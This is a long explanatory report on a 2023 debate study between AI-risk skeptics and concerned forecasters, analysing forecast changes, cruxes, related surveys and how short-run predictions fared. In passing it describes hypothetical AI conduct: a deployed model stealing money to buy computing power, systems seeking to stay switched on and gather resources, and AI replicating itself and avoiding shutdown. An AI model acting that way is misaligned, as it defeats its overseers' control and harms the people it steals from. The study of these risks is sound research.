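In one thread from April 2023, a skeptic with the alias Blake asked why an AI that wanted to kill everyone would be in a hurry, since it could live almost forever and had no reason to finish within a human lifetime. A moderator replied that the universe is expanding, so an AI that wanted as many resources as possible would lose some with every year of delay, and that humans who had built one such machine could build a rival. Another skeptic, Flint, answered that in that case the AI should forget about the Earth and leave quickly. Blake thought the scenario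 combined a brilliant mind with a stupid goal, and that an intelligent machine might be content to do mathematics beside a few solar panels. He also listed earlier fears that came to nothing, including the panic over Halley's Comet and the Y2K computer bug.

The moderator then turned from what an AI might want to what people might observe, and asked whether Blake would be more worried if a deployed language model hacked into bank accounts and used the money to buy itself more computing power. The organisers hoped the discussions would produce questions like this. Blake and the moderator could not settle what a superintelligent machine would want, but they could both say what they would think if a real AI system began stealing money.

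Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other side. Each had to summarise the other's views, and then the two tried to find cruxes together. The institute moderated and recorded about 35 of these hour-long calls, and a few others had no moderator. By the end, participants and staff had produced around 250 ideas for cruxes. The researchers turned 33 of the most promising into questions for quick forecasts of about ten minutes, and set aside an hour for more careful forecasts on each of four of them.

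### What counted as AI causing a catastrophe

Under the main question, AI would count as the cause of a catastrophe if more than 80% of a panel, chosen in advance from the funder's researchers, believed that the catastrophe would not have happened without AI technology developed after 2022. The panel serves to define the question, since no panelists would survive extinction. If all humans chose to become digital beings, it would not count as a catastrophe, even though biological humans would no longer exist.

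This is a broad idea of cause. Blake, discussing similar wording in the question about 60% of humanity dying, pointed out that a terrorist attack with a lethal virus designed using AI would probably qualify, and so would a nuclear war that began because AI had upset the balance of power. He expected people to use AI so widely by the end of the century that almost any catastrophe short of an asteroid strike would involve it. Someone who gives a low forecast on this question therefore thinks AI is unlikely to lead to the end of civilisation by almost any route, not just by machines turning against their makers.

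### Whether each side understood the other

At the end of the project, the researchers asked participants to name the three best arguments on each side, then compared each group's description of its own case with its opponents' description of it. The descriptions matched well. Concerned participants correctly reported that skeptics think extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing every human is hard, and that the arguments for risk are mostly theoretical. Skeptics correctly reported the concerned group's points about the speed of progress, the difficulty of making AI safe, and the commercial pressure on companies to be careless.

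When the concerned participants described the skeptics' case, their main themes left out the argument that 2100 is too soon. The skeptics, in turn, did not mention the concerned group's argument that humanity's survival would need many things to go right. This omission is odd because the argument is the reverse of the skeptics' own favourite, and it suggests that they understood the individual points better than the assumption that connected them. Skeptics also attributed to the concerned group an argument that its members made much less often themselves, that people should be cautious about an extreme danger even when it is unlikely.

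Most people thought well of their opponents. Seven of the 11 skeptics were satisfied or very satisfied with the concerned group, and one was dissatisfied. In the concerned group, six were satisfied or very satisfied with the skeptics, and three were dissatisfied or very dissatisfied. Some people on both sides still complained that the other side had misunderstood them or had the facts wrong. The researchers did not ask people directly whether they felt understood, and accept that there may be a deeper kind of understanding than being able to summarise an argument.

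### How far the forecasts moved

Jhrosenberg and colleagues announced the results in March 2024, and a peer-reviewed article on the study, *Belief Updating in AI-Risk Debates*, followed in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025. The forecasts of existential catastrophe in the 2024 report were:

| | Mean | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics, start | 0.54% | 0.10% | 0.0000001% to 3% |
| Skeptics, end | 0.46% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
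| Concerned, start | 28.4% | 25% | 4% to 65% |
| Concerned, end | 23.8% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The skeptics' median rose while their mean fell. Their highest forecast dropped from 3% to 2%, which lowers the mean of eleven people by 0.09 percentage points, enough to account for the whole decrease of 0.08. The other ten skeptics' forecasts, taken together, hardly changed or rose very slightly.

In the concerned group, six people lowered their forecasts, five left them alone and nobody raised theirs. If each change had been equally likely to go up or down, all six would have gone down only one time in 64. But the six were following the same news, so their changes were not independent, and this calculation overstates how unusual the pattern is. The skeptics showed no such pattern. Five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, one made a change only to correct a typing error, and one made no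 change.

The three concerned participants who credited the response of governments and the public lowered their forecasts from 60% to 30%, from 25% to 20% and from 21% to 18%, a total of 38 points. The mean forecast of the eleven-person group fell by 4.6 points, or about 51 points in total, so these three account for roughly three-quarters of the decline. If these three had not changed their forecasts, the group's mean would have gone from 28.4% to about 27%.

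One of the other three changed their forecast after learning more about how often other species died out after humans appeared. Another decided that some of the futures they worried about were better described as AI taking control than as existential catastrophe, which changed how they classified the outcomes more than how much they feared them. The third gave no explanation for the change. Only the first seems to have changed their mind about the danger because of an argument or a fact.

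The discussion, as well as outside news, may have contributed to the policy-related changes in forecasts. The participant who went from 60% to 30% said that the news was only part of the reason. The one who went from 21% to 18% had been thinking harder about regulation, which had barely figured in their original estimate, quite possibly because the project prompted them to. Skeptics had often argued that society would react to a growing threat, so a concerned participant who began to agree with them in May 2023 may have been responding to the headlines, the skeptics or both.

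The researchers cannot separate these influences because the study had no comparison group. They could have asked some participants in the 2022 tournament who did not join the collaboration to forecast the same question in April and again in June. Any change in their forecasts would have shown the effect of the news alone.

Rosenberg and colleagues noticed that concerned participants often said particular new policies would have little effect on their forecasts, yet several of them lowered their forecasts considerably after politicians began to pay attention to AI. Tetlock's political experts had erred in the opposite direction, changing their minds less than they had said they would. Both groups were poor judges of what would change their minds, which is a reason for caution about any study that relies on asking people this.

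### How much of the gap closed

The gap between the medians closed by 20% in percentage points but by only 8% in log-odds. The gap between the means closed even less on both scales:

| Gap between the groups | Start | End | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medians, in percentage points | 24.9 | 19.9 | 20% |
| Means, in percentage points | 27.9 | 23.3 | 16% |
| Medians, in log-odds (bits) | 8.4 | 7.7 | 8% |
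| Means, in log-odds (bits) | 6.2 | 6.1 | 2% |

A group's mean probability depends mostly on its highest forecasts, so the skeptics' mean fell when one person went from 3% to 2%. The median better represents the typical member of either group, but in a group of eleven it is one person's forecast. A change in the median from 25% to 20% may therefore reflect a single participant, and one person did report that change.

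The groups updated little. Their ranges did not overlap at the start, and they still did not at the end, when the highest skeptic forecast was 2% and the lowest concerned forecast was 2.4%. The researchers call this "mild convergence", which may be an overstatement, since so much of the change came from people who had been watching the news.

But some individual forecasts changed a lot. One participant halved their forecast in two months. Among the skeptics, the lowest forecast rose from one in a billion to one in a million, so whoever gave the one-in-a-billion forecast raised it at least a thousandfold. In log-odds this is about ten bits, more than the distance between the two groups' medians. The one-in-a-billion forecast may also have been the typing error, in which case that forecaster didn't change their mind. Even if it was sincere, the change has little practical consequence.

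Nine of the skeptics changed their forecasts for reasons other than a typing error, so "barely updated" is also misleading. Their changes cancelled out. A person who reads the arguments and goes from 0.1% to 0.2% has responded to them, and so has one who goes from 0.2% to 0.1%, but together these changes can leave the median unchanged. A stable median therefore does not show that the participants had closed minds.

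Rosenberg and colleagues present the 2023 collaboration as evidence against the objection that poor engagement and misunderstanding explained the disagreement in the 2022 tournament. They call this evidence "moderate" in their summary and "strong" in their conclusion. Moderate seems right. The skeptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, read the case for risk, questioned some of its best-informed advocates and ended up at 0.12%. If they had been at 0.1% mainly because they didn't know the arguments, many of them should have ended well above that. The evidence is weaker for the concerned group, whose members spent less than half as much time and had no assigned reading from the other side. All of the evidence comes from 22 people over a single spring, when the news about AI was unusually eventful.

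## Why the groups stayed apart

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four reasons why eight weeks of discussion changed so little. The groups might have misunderstood each other, expected different events before 2030, expected different things in the longer run, or disagreed about how the world works in ways that go beyond AI. They estimated that any single event before 2030 would explain at most about a tenth of the gap, so most of the gap must have another explanation.

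### Whether misunderstanding kept them apart

The two groups described each other's arguments well at the end of the project. Stella, a concerned participant, summarized the skeptics' argument that the case for risk often relies on long lines of reasoning with no direct evidence, uses vague terms such as "intelligence", and belongs to a class of arguments that are often wrong. Kim, a skeptic, summarized one of the concerned group's points, that even if humans could release very capable AI safely, they wouldn't, because they were already not being careful.

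People can summarise an argument correctly without understanding why others find it convincing. A stricter test than the researchers' own comparison would be to have judges guess which side wrote each summary.

In April 2023 Eve, a skeptic, posted an argument on the project's forum against the well-known story in which an AI told to make paper clips kills everyone to get more resources. The argument was that engineers use a technique called regularization, which in effect gives a system limited goals, such as making many clips quickly and cheaply, and that a system with such a goal gains nothing by taking over the planet. Wesley, a concerned participant, replied that the researchers who worry about AI mostly don't rely on the paper clip story, and linked to a mathematical paper on why AI systems might seek power. Eve objected that the paper never mentioned regularization. Wesley answered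 that its results covered systems with limited goals, whatever word it used for them.

Eve and Wesley took almost three weeks to work out what they disagreed about. Eve thought the paper might describe systems that exploit loopholes in their instructions, which is a nuisance, whereas Wesley thought it described something that could become dangerous in a very capable system. Clearing up the misunderstanding showed them where they really disagreed, but it did not settle the argument.

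Ignorance of the arguments may matter more outside the 2023 study. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people who work on AI and received 111 responses. He asked how well they knew terms from AI safety research, such as "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all find it useful to stay switched on and gather resources. Of those who answered, 63% had at most heard of the term. Among people who knew little about "scalable oversight", which means methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors, 41% agreed that humans can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 15% of those who knew the term well.

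Field suggests that skepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from rejecting it. His data support this only weakly. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. Worry about AI could also lead people to read about its dangers, rather than the reverse. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey. People may also have the idea without knowing the term. Only 21% knew "instrumental convergence" at least fairly well, but 51% agreed that advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control.

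Field also gave each person a short passage to read, chosen at random from three warnings about technology and an ordinary news article about AI misuse. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 per passage, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) found larger changes. In March 2026 Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised objections for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions after that. Eighty-nine people completed an anonymous survey before and after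 the event. It asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power if companies carried on largely unimpeded.

| Knowledge of the arguments beforehand | People | Raised their estimate | No change | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% |
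| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% |

The pattern fits the idea that an argument has the most effect the first time someone hears it. But the audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and their median estimate was already about 50% beforehand. Soares was both the speaker and one of the researchers. The "expert" result depends on two people, and the survey asked about prior knowledge only after the talk, which may have changed how people rated it.

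Before the talk at the Harvard event, attendees who knew the arguments well gave about the same estimates as those who didn't. In Field's survey, people who knew more were somewhat more worried. These results are hard to compare because few confident skeptics would have gone to the Harvard event.

The Harvard audience's mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, which multiplies the odds by about 1.3. The same change in odds would raise a skeptic's estimate from 0.10% to 0.13%, and the skeptics' median in 2023 ended at 0.12%. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that the skeptics' response to the arguments may have been fairly ordinary.

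Misunderstanding may explain some of the disagreement among AI researchers who have never read about the subject, but it is a poor explanation for the gap in the 2023 study.

### Similar fears, different dates

Both groups expected AI to surpass humans at most cognitive work by 2100, and both thought it might do great harm eventually. At one participant's suggestion, Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years. The set included extinction, AI halving the human population, and AI reducing average human well-being to below 4 on a ten-point scale. The median forecasts for at least one of these outcomes were:

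| Period | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None of these within a thousand years | 60% | 70% |

The medians for the separate periods do not have to add up, because each may come from a different person. In the last row, the skeptics put the chance of severe harm at 30% and the concerned group put it at 40%.

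The researchers changed both the list of harms and the period, so the closer forecasts don't show that the groups reconciled their views. At the end of the study, the groups' odds of existential catastrophe by 2100 differed by a factor of about 200. The factor was 6.5 for the wider list of harms by 2100, and 1.6 for the same list over a thousand years. On the log-odds scale, most of the narrowing therefore came from counting lesser harms, and the rest from allowing more time.

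The groups also had different harms in mind. The median concerned participant gave a 12% chance that AI would intentionally cause human extinction by 2100, compared with 0.02% for the median skeptic. Their forecasts for extinction through human misuse of AI were much closer, at 0.5% for the concerned group and 0.03% for the skeptics. Skeptics gave a 4% chance that people would misuse AI in ways that cause a large fall in well-being, slightly higher than the concerned group's 2%. Two people who both expect a 30% to 40% chance of disaster may therefore want very different precautions.

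The groups' expectations differed most clearly on when AI will replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450, and three of the eleven skeptics answered "never".

The skeptics expected AI to beat humans at almost all cognitive work by 2100 but not to become dominant for another 350 years. In follow-up calls, the researchers asked three of them why. They expected a long tail of important tasks to still need people, as has happened with self-driving cars. They thought AI would learn to handle physical objects much later than it learned to reason, and that without this skill it could not easily gain control of resources. They also thought AI might run short of useful training data, and that companies and governments might decide not to use it widely because of cost or caution. The median skeptic gave a 20.4% chance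 that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without wide use, compared with 4% for the concerned group.

Kim also debated how fast AI would progress with Xander, a concerned participant. Kim argued that many technologies help to improve themselves without causing an explosion in progress. Books made it easier to write more books, and trucks carried parts for more trucks. He added that AI companies could already hire many more clever people but choose not to, so AI researchers who cost as much as human ones might change little. Xander replied that copies of an AI would cost far less than human researchers, and that the number of people inventing things had always limited growth. Dean, another skeptic, answered that more AI needs more chips and data centres, which take years to build.

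The groups' economic forecasts also reflected these expectations. The median concerned participant gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, and the median skeptic gave 2%. The highest probability from any skeptic was 11.2%, below the lowest from any concerned participant, 15%.

Even if such growth happened, the participants would disagree about what it meant. Ten of the 22 said it would make them more worried about existential catastrophe, eight said less worried, and four said it would make no difference. Some thought it would show that humans could control powerful AI, while others thought that AI capable of so much useful work could also be dangerous. The ten who would worry more included five from each group, so this disagreement did not match the division between the groups.

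A different method also points to disagreement over how events will unfold. *Why They Disagree* uses several language models to extract the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast between 2018 and March 2026. The latest version, from September 2026, now separates forecasts from present facts, giving it five types of premise. The researchers paired optimistic arguments about existential risk with pessimistic ones and looked for "root" disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers settled the others. They also calculated how many disagreements of each type to expect if people disagreed equally often about everything they mentioned.

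| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Expected share |
|---|---|---|
| Causes and effects | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Present facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |

The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both treated human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expected capabilities to arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, with many good AI systems countering the bad ones. Yampolskiy thought that controlling superhuman AI indefinitely was impossible and that there would be no second chance after a failure.

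The podcast analysis is limited because it relied on language models to decide which disagreements were fundamental and to infer the 42.5% of value premises that speakers left unsaid. The reasons people give in interviews may also differ from the ones that convinced them. Still, the 2023 participants, a different group who debated for weeks in a private forum, also argued mostly about what AI would do and how people would respond.

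This explanation is limited, because someone who expects humans to stay in charge until 2450 can hardly give a high probability to AI wiping them out by 2100. The difference in dates shows where the groups disagree, but it doesn't explain why careful people who had read the same essays and argued with each other chose such different dates.

### Which outcome needs special evidence

Both groups in the 2023 study accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The skeptics thought it was the claim that humanity, after hundreds of thousands of years, would die out within one lifetime. The concerned participants thought it was the claim that people would survive alongside something more intelligent, pointing out that many large animals and the other human species disappeared after *Homo sapiens* arrived.

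Wesley explained the difference to the skeptic Blake by describing a car that keeps going faster because its accelerator is stuck, while the driver still steers. Wesley could not say exactly how the driver would crash, but he expected it to happen unless someone fixed the engine. Another observer might note that the car had travelled a long way safely and predict more of the same. Blake accepted that the car might well crash. He objected that, because the forecast had to come true by 2100, the concerned group was confidently predicting a crash between mile 1 and mile 1.1.

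Teshi, a concerned participant, called the two ways of reasoning "default-success" and "default-failure". In default-success reasoning, a skeptic lists the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiplies their probabilities. Teshi and many others in the concerned group used default-failure reasoning, multiplying the probabilities of the things that must go right for humanity to survive.

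Forecasters can reach very different estimates depending on whether they list the steps to catastrophe or the steps to survival. As an invented example, suppose catastrophe requires five things to go wrong, each with a probability of 25%. Multiplying them gives about 0.1%, the skeptics' starting median. Now suppose instead that survival requires five things to go right, each with a probability of 94.4%. Multiplying those gives 75%, which leaves a 25% chance of catastrophe, the concerned group's starting median. Neither list looks unreasonable, but adding steps to either one makes its outcome appear less likely.

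Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if each one takes the earlier steps into account. The carelessness or bad luck behind one failure may also make the next more likely. If the first of the five failures has a 25% chance and each later one has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the probability of catastrophe is about 10% instead of 0.1%. In the list for survival, if the first success has a 94.4% chance and each later one has a 99% chance given the earlier ones, the probability of catastrophe falls from 25% to about 9%. With these numbers, allowing for the links between steps would remove nearly all of the gap. Real forecasters did not use such simple lists, but both camps should check whether their steps are as independent as they assume.

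The skeptics distrusted arguments with many steps, while the concerned participants thought history was a poor guide to something so new. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that each side knew the weakness of its own approach. The concerned group knew that many predictions of radical change had failed, and the skeptics knew that large changes sometimes happen quickly and that no past case matches AI exactly.

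Some evidence from outside this study suggests the difference goes beyond AI. In the 2022 tournament, the experts gave every extinction risk a higher probability than the superforecasters did. But several facts count against a simple contrast between people who trust history and people who trust theory. The skeptics expected AI to surpass humans at most cognitive work this century, which hardly suggests an attachment to slow change. The concerned group also used history when they cited extinct species. On the podcast, pessimists used slightly longer arguments than optimists, averaging 5.85 premises against 5.47. *Why They Disagree* found, however, that both sides used a similar mix of facts, forecasts, causes and values after adjusting for topic.

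In the 2023 study, the researchers inferred these worldviews from the debate about AI itself, and they call their account a set of observations. They did not ask participants to judge many-step arguments on an unrelated subject. If skeptics distrust such arguments about AI only because they dislike the conclusions, their distrust does not reflect a worldview. The researchers suggest testing whether the same people split the same way in other debates.

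### Explanations the study could not exclude

The researchers recruited from opposite ends of the debate, so the study had no group with intermediate views. Forecasters who put the risk at 3% or 5% might have changed their estimates more easily in either direction, or explained why they rejected both sides' starting assumptions.

Both groups were small, and Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that members of each group disagreed so much about what future events would mean that the study may have measured many views instead of two. Some of the answers were also unstable. For one question, participants had to suppose that AI had killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. When they spent about ten minutes on it, this was one of the most alarming possibilities for the concerned group. When they spent about an hour, the median concerned participant said it would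 lower their forecast of existential catastrophe to 17%, presumably because it might shock governments into action. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. Since 50 more minutes could reverse the direction of an answer, small changes in the main forecast do not deserve much weight either.

The skeptics worked for much longer than the concerned group, but their median odds changed slightly less. The extra hours may have had little effect, or the skeptics may have needed them to change their odds at all. Nobody tested whether the concerned group would have moved further with equal time and preparation, so it is hard to say what longer discussion would do.

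The concerned participants came to the study through its funder, Open Philanthropy, and the wider effective altruism movement, which tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible. People who share colleagues and reading may also share assumptions that none of them thinks to question. The concerned participants agreed with each other more than the skeptics did about how future events would affect their forecasts. That may be because they belong to the same community, or because they have a more developed theory of the danger.

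It is harder to assess how much group loyalty kept the groups apart. The researchers asked participants to imagine that, by 2030, at least three of five well-known AI safety researchers had said their estimates of the probability of existential catastrophe had halved. This scenario was among the most informative for the concerned group. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered said it would not change their forecasts at all. The skeptics would learn most from hearing that superforecasters had become more worried.

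People could have good reasons for answering this way. The researchers think that most participants meant they would take a trusted person's change of mind as a sign of new evidence, not that they would copy their friends. Gus, a skeptic, wrote of the safety researchers, "They seem to think very differently to me". Still, someone who distrusts the other side's judgment mainly because the other side disagrees with them can't learn anything from an opponent's change of mind.

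Motivated reasoning, or reaching the conclusion one wants to reach, may have affected both sides. People who have built a career on preventing an AI disaster, or a reputation on distrusting dramatic predictions, might find it painful to change sides. Field found a pattern that could reflect such wishes. People who wanted to develop very capable AI soon averaged 3.4 on a five-point scale of agreement that humans can always switch off a misbehaving AI, while people who never wanted to build very capable AI averaged 1.8. But these two beliefs are logically connected, unlike some of the ones that Jervis found suspicious, because being unable to switch off a dangerous AI would be a good reason not to build it.

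Of these explanations, different expectations about what AI will do have the best support, because they appear in the participants' forecasts, their forum arguments and an independent analysis of other people's debates. Differences in worldview are a plausible reason for those expectations, but researchers have not yet measured worldview separately from opinions about AI. Loyalty and motivated reasoning may add to both differences. In the 2023 study, the participants knew which side their opponents were on. To test for loyalty, researchers could show both groups the same new argument about AI and randomly vary whether it appeared to come from a safety researcher or a superforecaster.

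## Scoring the short-run forecasts

The 2023 study's forecasts about 2100 can't be scored yet, but the superforecasters and experts in the 2022 tournament also made forecasts with much earlier deadlines. By mid-2025, events had settled 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. If one group had done clearly better on those, that would be some reason to trust it more on the rest.

### The settled questions of 2022

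The 38 questions covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and progress in AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

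Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. The institute attributes this to the many questions about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. Such questions should have suited the superforecasters, because they favour people who expect little change, but the superforecasters did not come out ahead. The median of many people's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than an individual's, but there was only weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule and no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

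Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. The tournament asked about three tests of language models: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). It also asked when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. The median superforecaster expected this in 2035 and the median expert in 2030, but AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The table gives the probability that each group assigned to what happened.

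| Result | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' probability divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

The experts' forecasts were closer than the superforecasters' on all four results, but further off on climate technology, where both groups expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

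The AI and climate experts both expected faster progress in their own fields than the superforecasters did. This helped the experts' scores on AI and hurt them on climate, which may partly explain why the overall scores were so close. The AI experts and the hydrogen experts were different people, so the pattern doesn't show that AI experts tend to exaggerate. But it is a reason not to assume that someone who was right to expect rapid change in one field will be right to expect it in others.

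### Four results or one surprise

The last column of the table lists likelihood ratios. Suppose someone in 2022 was undecided, at 50%, about whether to trust the experts' view of AI progress over the other group's. If the four results were independent, that person could multiply the ratios to get about 65, which would raise their confidence in the experts to more than 98%.

But the results are not independent. Language models improved faster than most people expected, which raised their scores on all the tests. If the four results amount to a single surprise, the ratio is closer to 3 and the person should be about 75% confident in the experts. The right ratio is probably between that and the ratio for independent results, because a model that answers multiple-choice questions well still needs further abilities to solve olympiad problems.

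Even the larger figure is only weak evidence about extinction. If this person also weighted the two groups' 2022 forecasts of extinction from AI, 3% and 0.38%, by how far they trusted each group, their own forecast would have started at about 1.7%. After the four results, it would be 2.3% if they counted as one surprise and just under 3% if they counted as four. The scores could raise it no further, even if accuracy about test results carried over perfectly to accuracy about extinction.

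The Forecasting Research Institute compared tournament participants' accuracy on the settled questions with their forecasts of various long-term risks, and every correlation was close to zero. People who had forecast well were about as likely to be worried as unworried. But a score based on 38 questions, many of them unrelated to AI, is a noisy measure of skill, so a link between forecasting AI well and worrying about it could exist without showing up in these correlations.

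### Forecasts made since 2025

The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt had already tested whether forecasters adjust after such a surprise, using forecasts of AI test results that he collected between 2021 and 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the forecasts of both AI researchers and superforecasters were much too low at first. By the second year the researchers had improved, but the superforecasters were still underestimating progress.

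The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which asks AI scientists, economists, people in industry and superforecasters for their predictions. In late 2025 it asked how well the best AI model would do on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert forecast 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, matching the 2030 forecast. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that recent results suggest the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress.

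That conclusion is probably right, but this result is weak evidence for it. The test had only 15 problems, so each was worth nearly 7 percentage points. According to a note at the end of the report, when the institute asked the question, four models had each solved one problem, for a total of three different problems between them. GPT-5.2 solved five, about three more than the median expert's forecast of 14% implied.

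The panel's spring 2026 forecasts held up a little better. Between 20 April and 11 May, panelists predicted the "time horizon" AI would reach by the end of the year. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, defines this as the length of software task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long a human expert would need. The panel's questions used a success rate of 80%, at which the best model's horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened.

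The median forecasts for the end of 2026 were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 hours from superforecasters and 3 hours from the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This exceeded the public's forecast and, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* notes, was already close to the expert and superforecaster medians with more than seven months of the year left. On a scale where each doubling counts equally, the model had covered nearly nine-tenths of the rise that experts expected for the whole year.

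In *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked a wider range of forecasts, from several groups, against 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most, and AI experts had underestimated it less. Only the leaders of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, and only slightly. The results favour Todd's side of the debate, since he had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, but he counts himself among those who underestimated progress.

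"Almost everyone" may be too strong. Epoch AI examined predictions for 2025 from 421 people. AI Digest, a newsletter and website, had recruited them mainly from its own readers. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and most were worried about the outcome. In both respects they resembled the concerned group of 2023. Their median forecasts of test results were mostly close, though one was too low. The researcher Ajeya Cotra came third. She had put the arrival of transformative AI around 2040, at a time when the tournament's superforecasters implied something like 2080.

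People who expect rapid progress have, on the whole, forecast recent AI progress better than people who don't. This is the only respect in which events since 2022 have clearly favoured one side. How far it favours the concerned group is less clear, because the AI Digest survey had no matching group of skeptics, and a company leader can correctly expect rapid progress while thinking that the danger is small.

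### Whether long-run views moved

Superforecasters have moved towards the experts on how important AI will be. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the panel asked what level AI would reach by 2040 on a scale of importance devised by the writer Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the average expert forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the average superforecaster forecast from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap fell by about half in nine months.

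Most individuals changed little, with 74% ending within one level of their earlier forecast. The survey can't show why the rest moved. Some may have noticed that their earlier forecasts were too low, and others may have been using better models at work.

Dates for human-level AI show a similar change. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 20.5% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2050 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) existed, while the AI experts gave 46%. Only five AI experts answered this question (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). In 2026 the panel defined AGI as a system that beats a very good professional at nearly all the desk work in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Experts and superforecasters both gave an 80% chance that most panelists would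 agree it existed before 2100. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

Multiplying those figures gives superforecasters roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2047, twice their 2022 figure for 2050, and gives experts about 40% by 2050. The comparison is only rough, because the wording and the people had changed and medians of separate answers don't strictly multiply. It still suggests that the wide gap between the two groups in 2022 has almost closed.

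The forecasts of catastrophe look different. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that in late spring 2026 the experts on its panel put the chance of AI causing a disaster that kills at least 10% of humanity at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. In 2022 AI experts gave a very similar event a 12% chance by 2100, which implies about a 4.5% chance by 2050 if the risk is spread evenly over the years. The 2026 panel therefore looks no more worried than the 2022 experts, and perhaps less, although it includes many people who don't study AI's dangers and the even spread is only an assumption.

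Panelists also judged AI's importance separately from its danger. In spring 2026, 69.8% of superforecasters and 57.5% of experts expected AI's overall effect on the United States over 20 years to be positive. The superforecasters, the more optimistic group, had also raised their estimate of AI's importance the most.

Other surveys produce very different numbers. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports a December 2024 survey in which the median researcher put the chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment at 10%, with a quarter at 1% or below and a quarter at 25% or above. Disempowerment, in which people survive but lose control of their future, is a much broader outcome than mass death. That may explain part of the difference, and who was surveyed may explain much of the rest.

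No published survey appears to have asked the same 22 people the 2023 question again. It is therefore unclear whether, or by how much, the skeptics raised their forecasts of existential catastrophe after AI won an olympiad gold medal ten years before the superforecasters' median date. The panel also made its catastrophe forecasts before the security incidents that AI companies disclosed from July 2026 onwards.

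### The cruxes of 2023, so far

The 2023 participants chose their own cruxes as tests. Most have a deadline of 2030, so in 2026 those cruxes can already have come true but cannot yet have failed.

Rosenberg and colleagues found that one of the questions that would most narrow the disagreement was whether METR or a similar group would report, before 2030, that an AI could replicate itself without human help, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the concerned and skeptical groups. The skeptics said that real demonstrations of this kind would shift their views, and the concerned group said that years of progress without one would reassure them.

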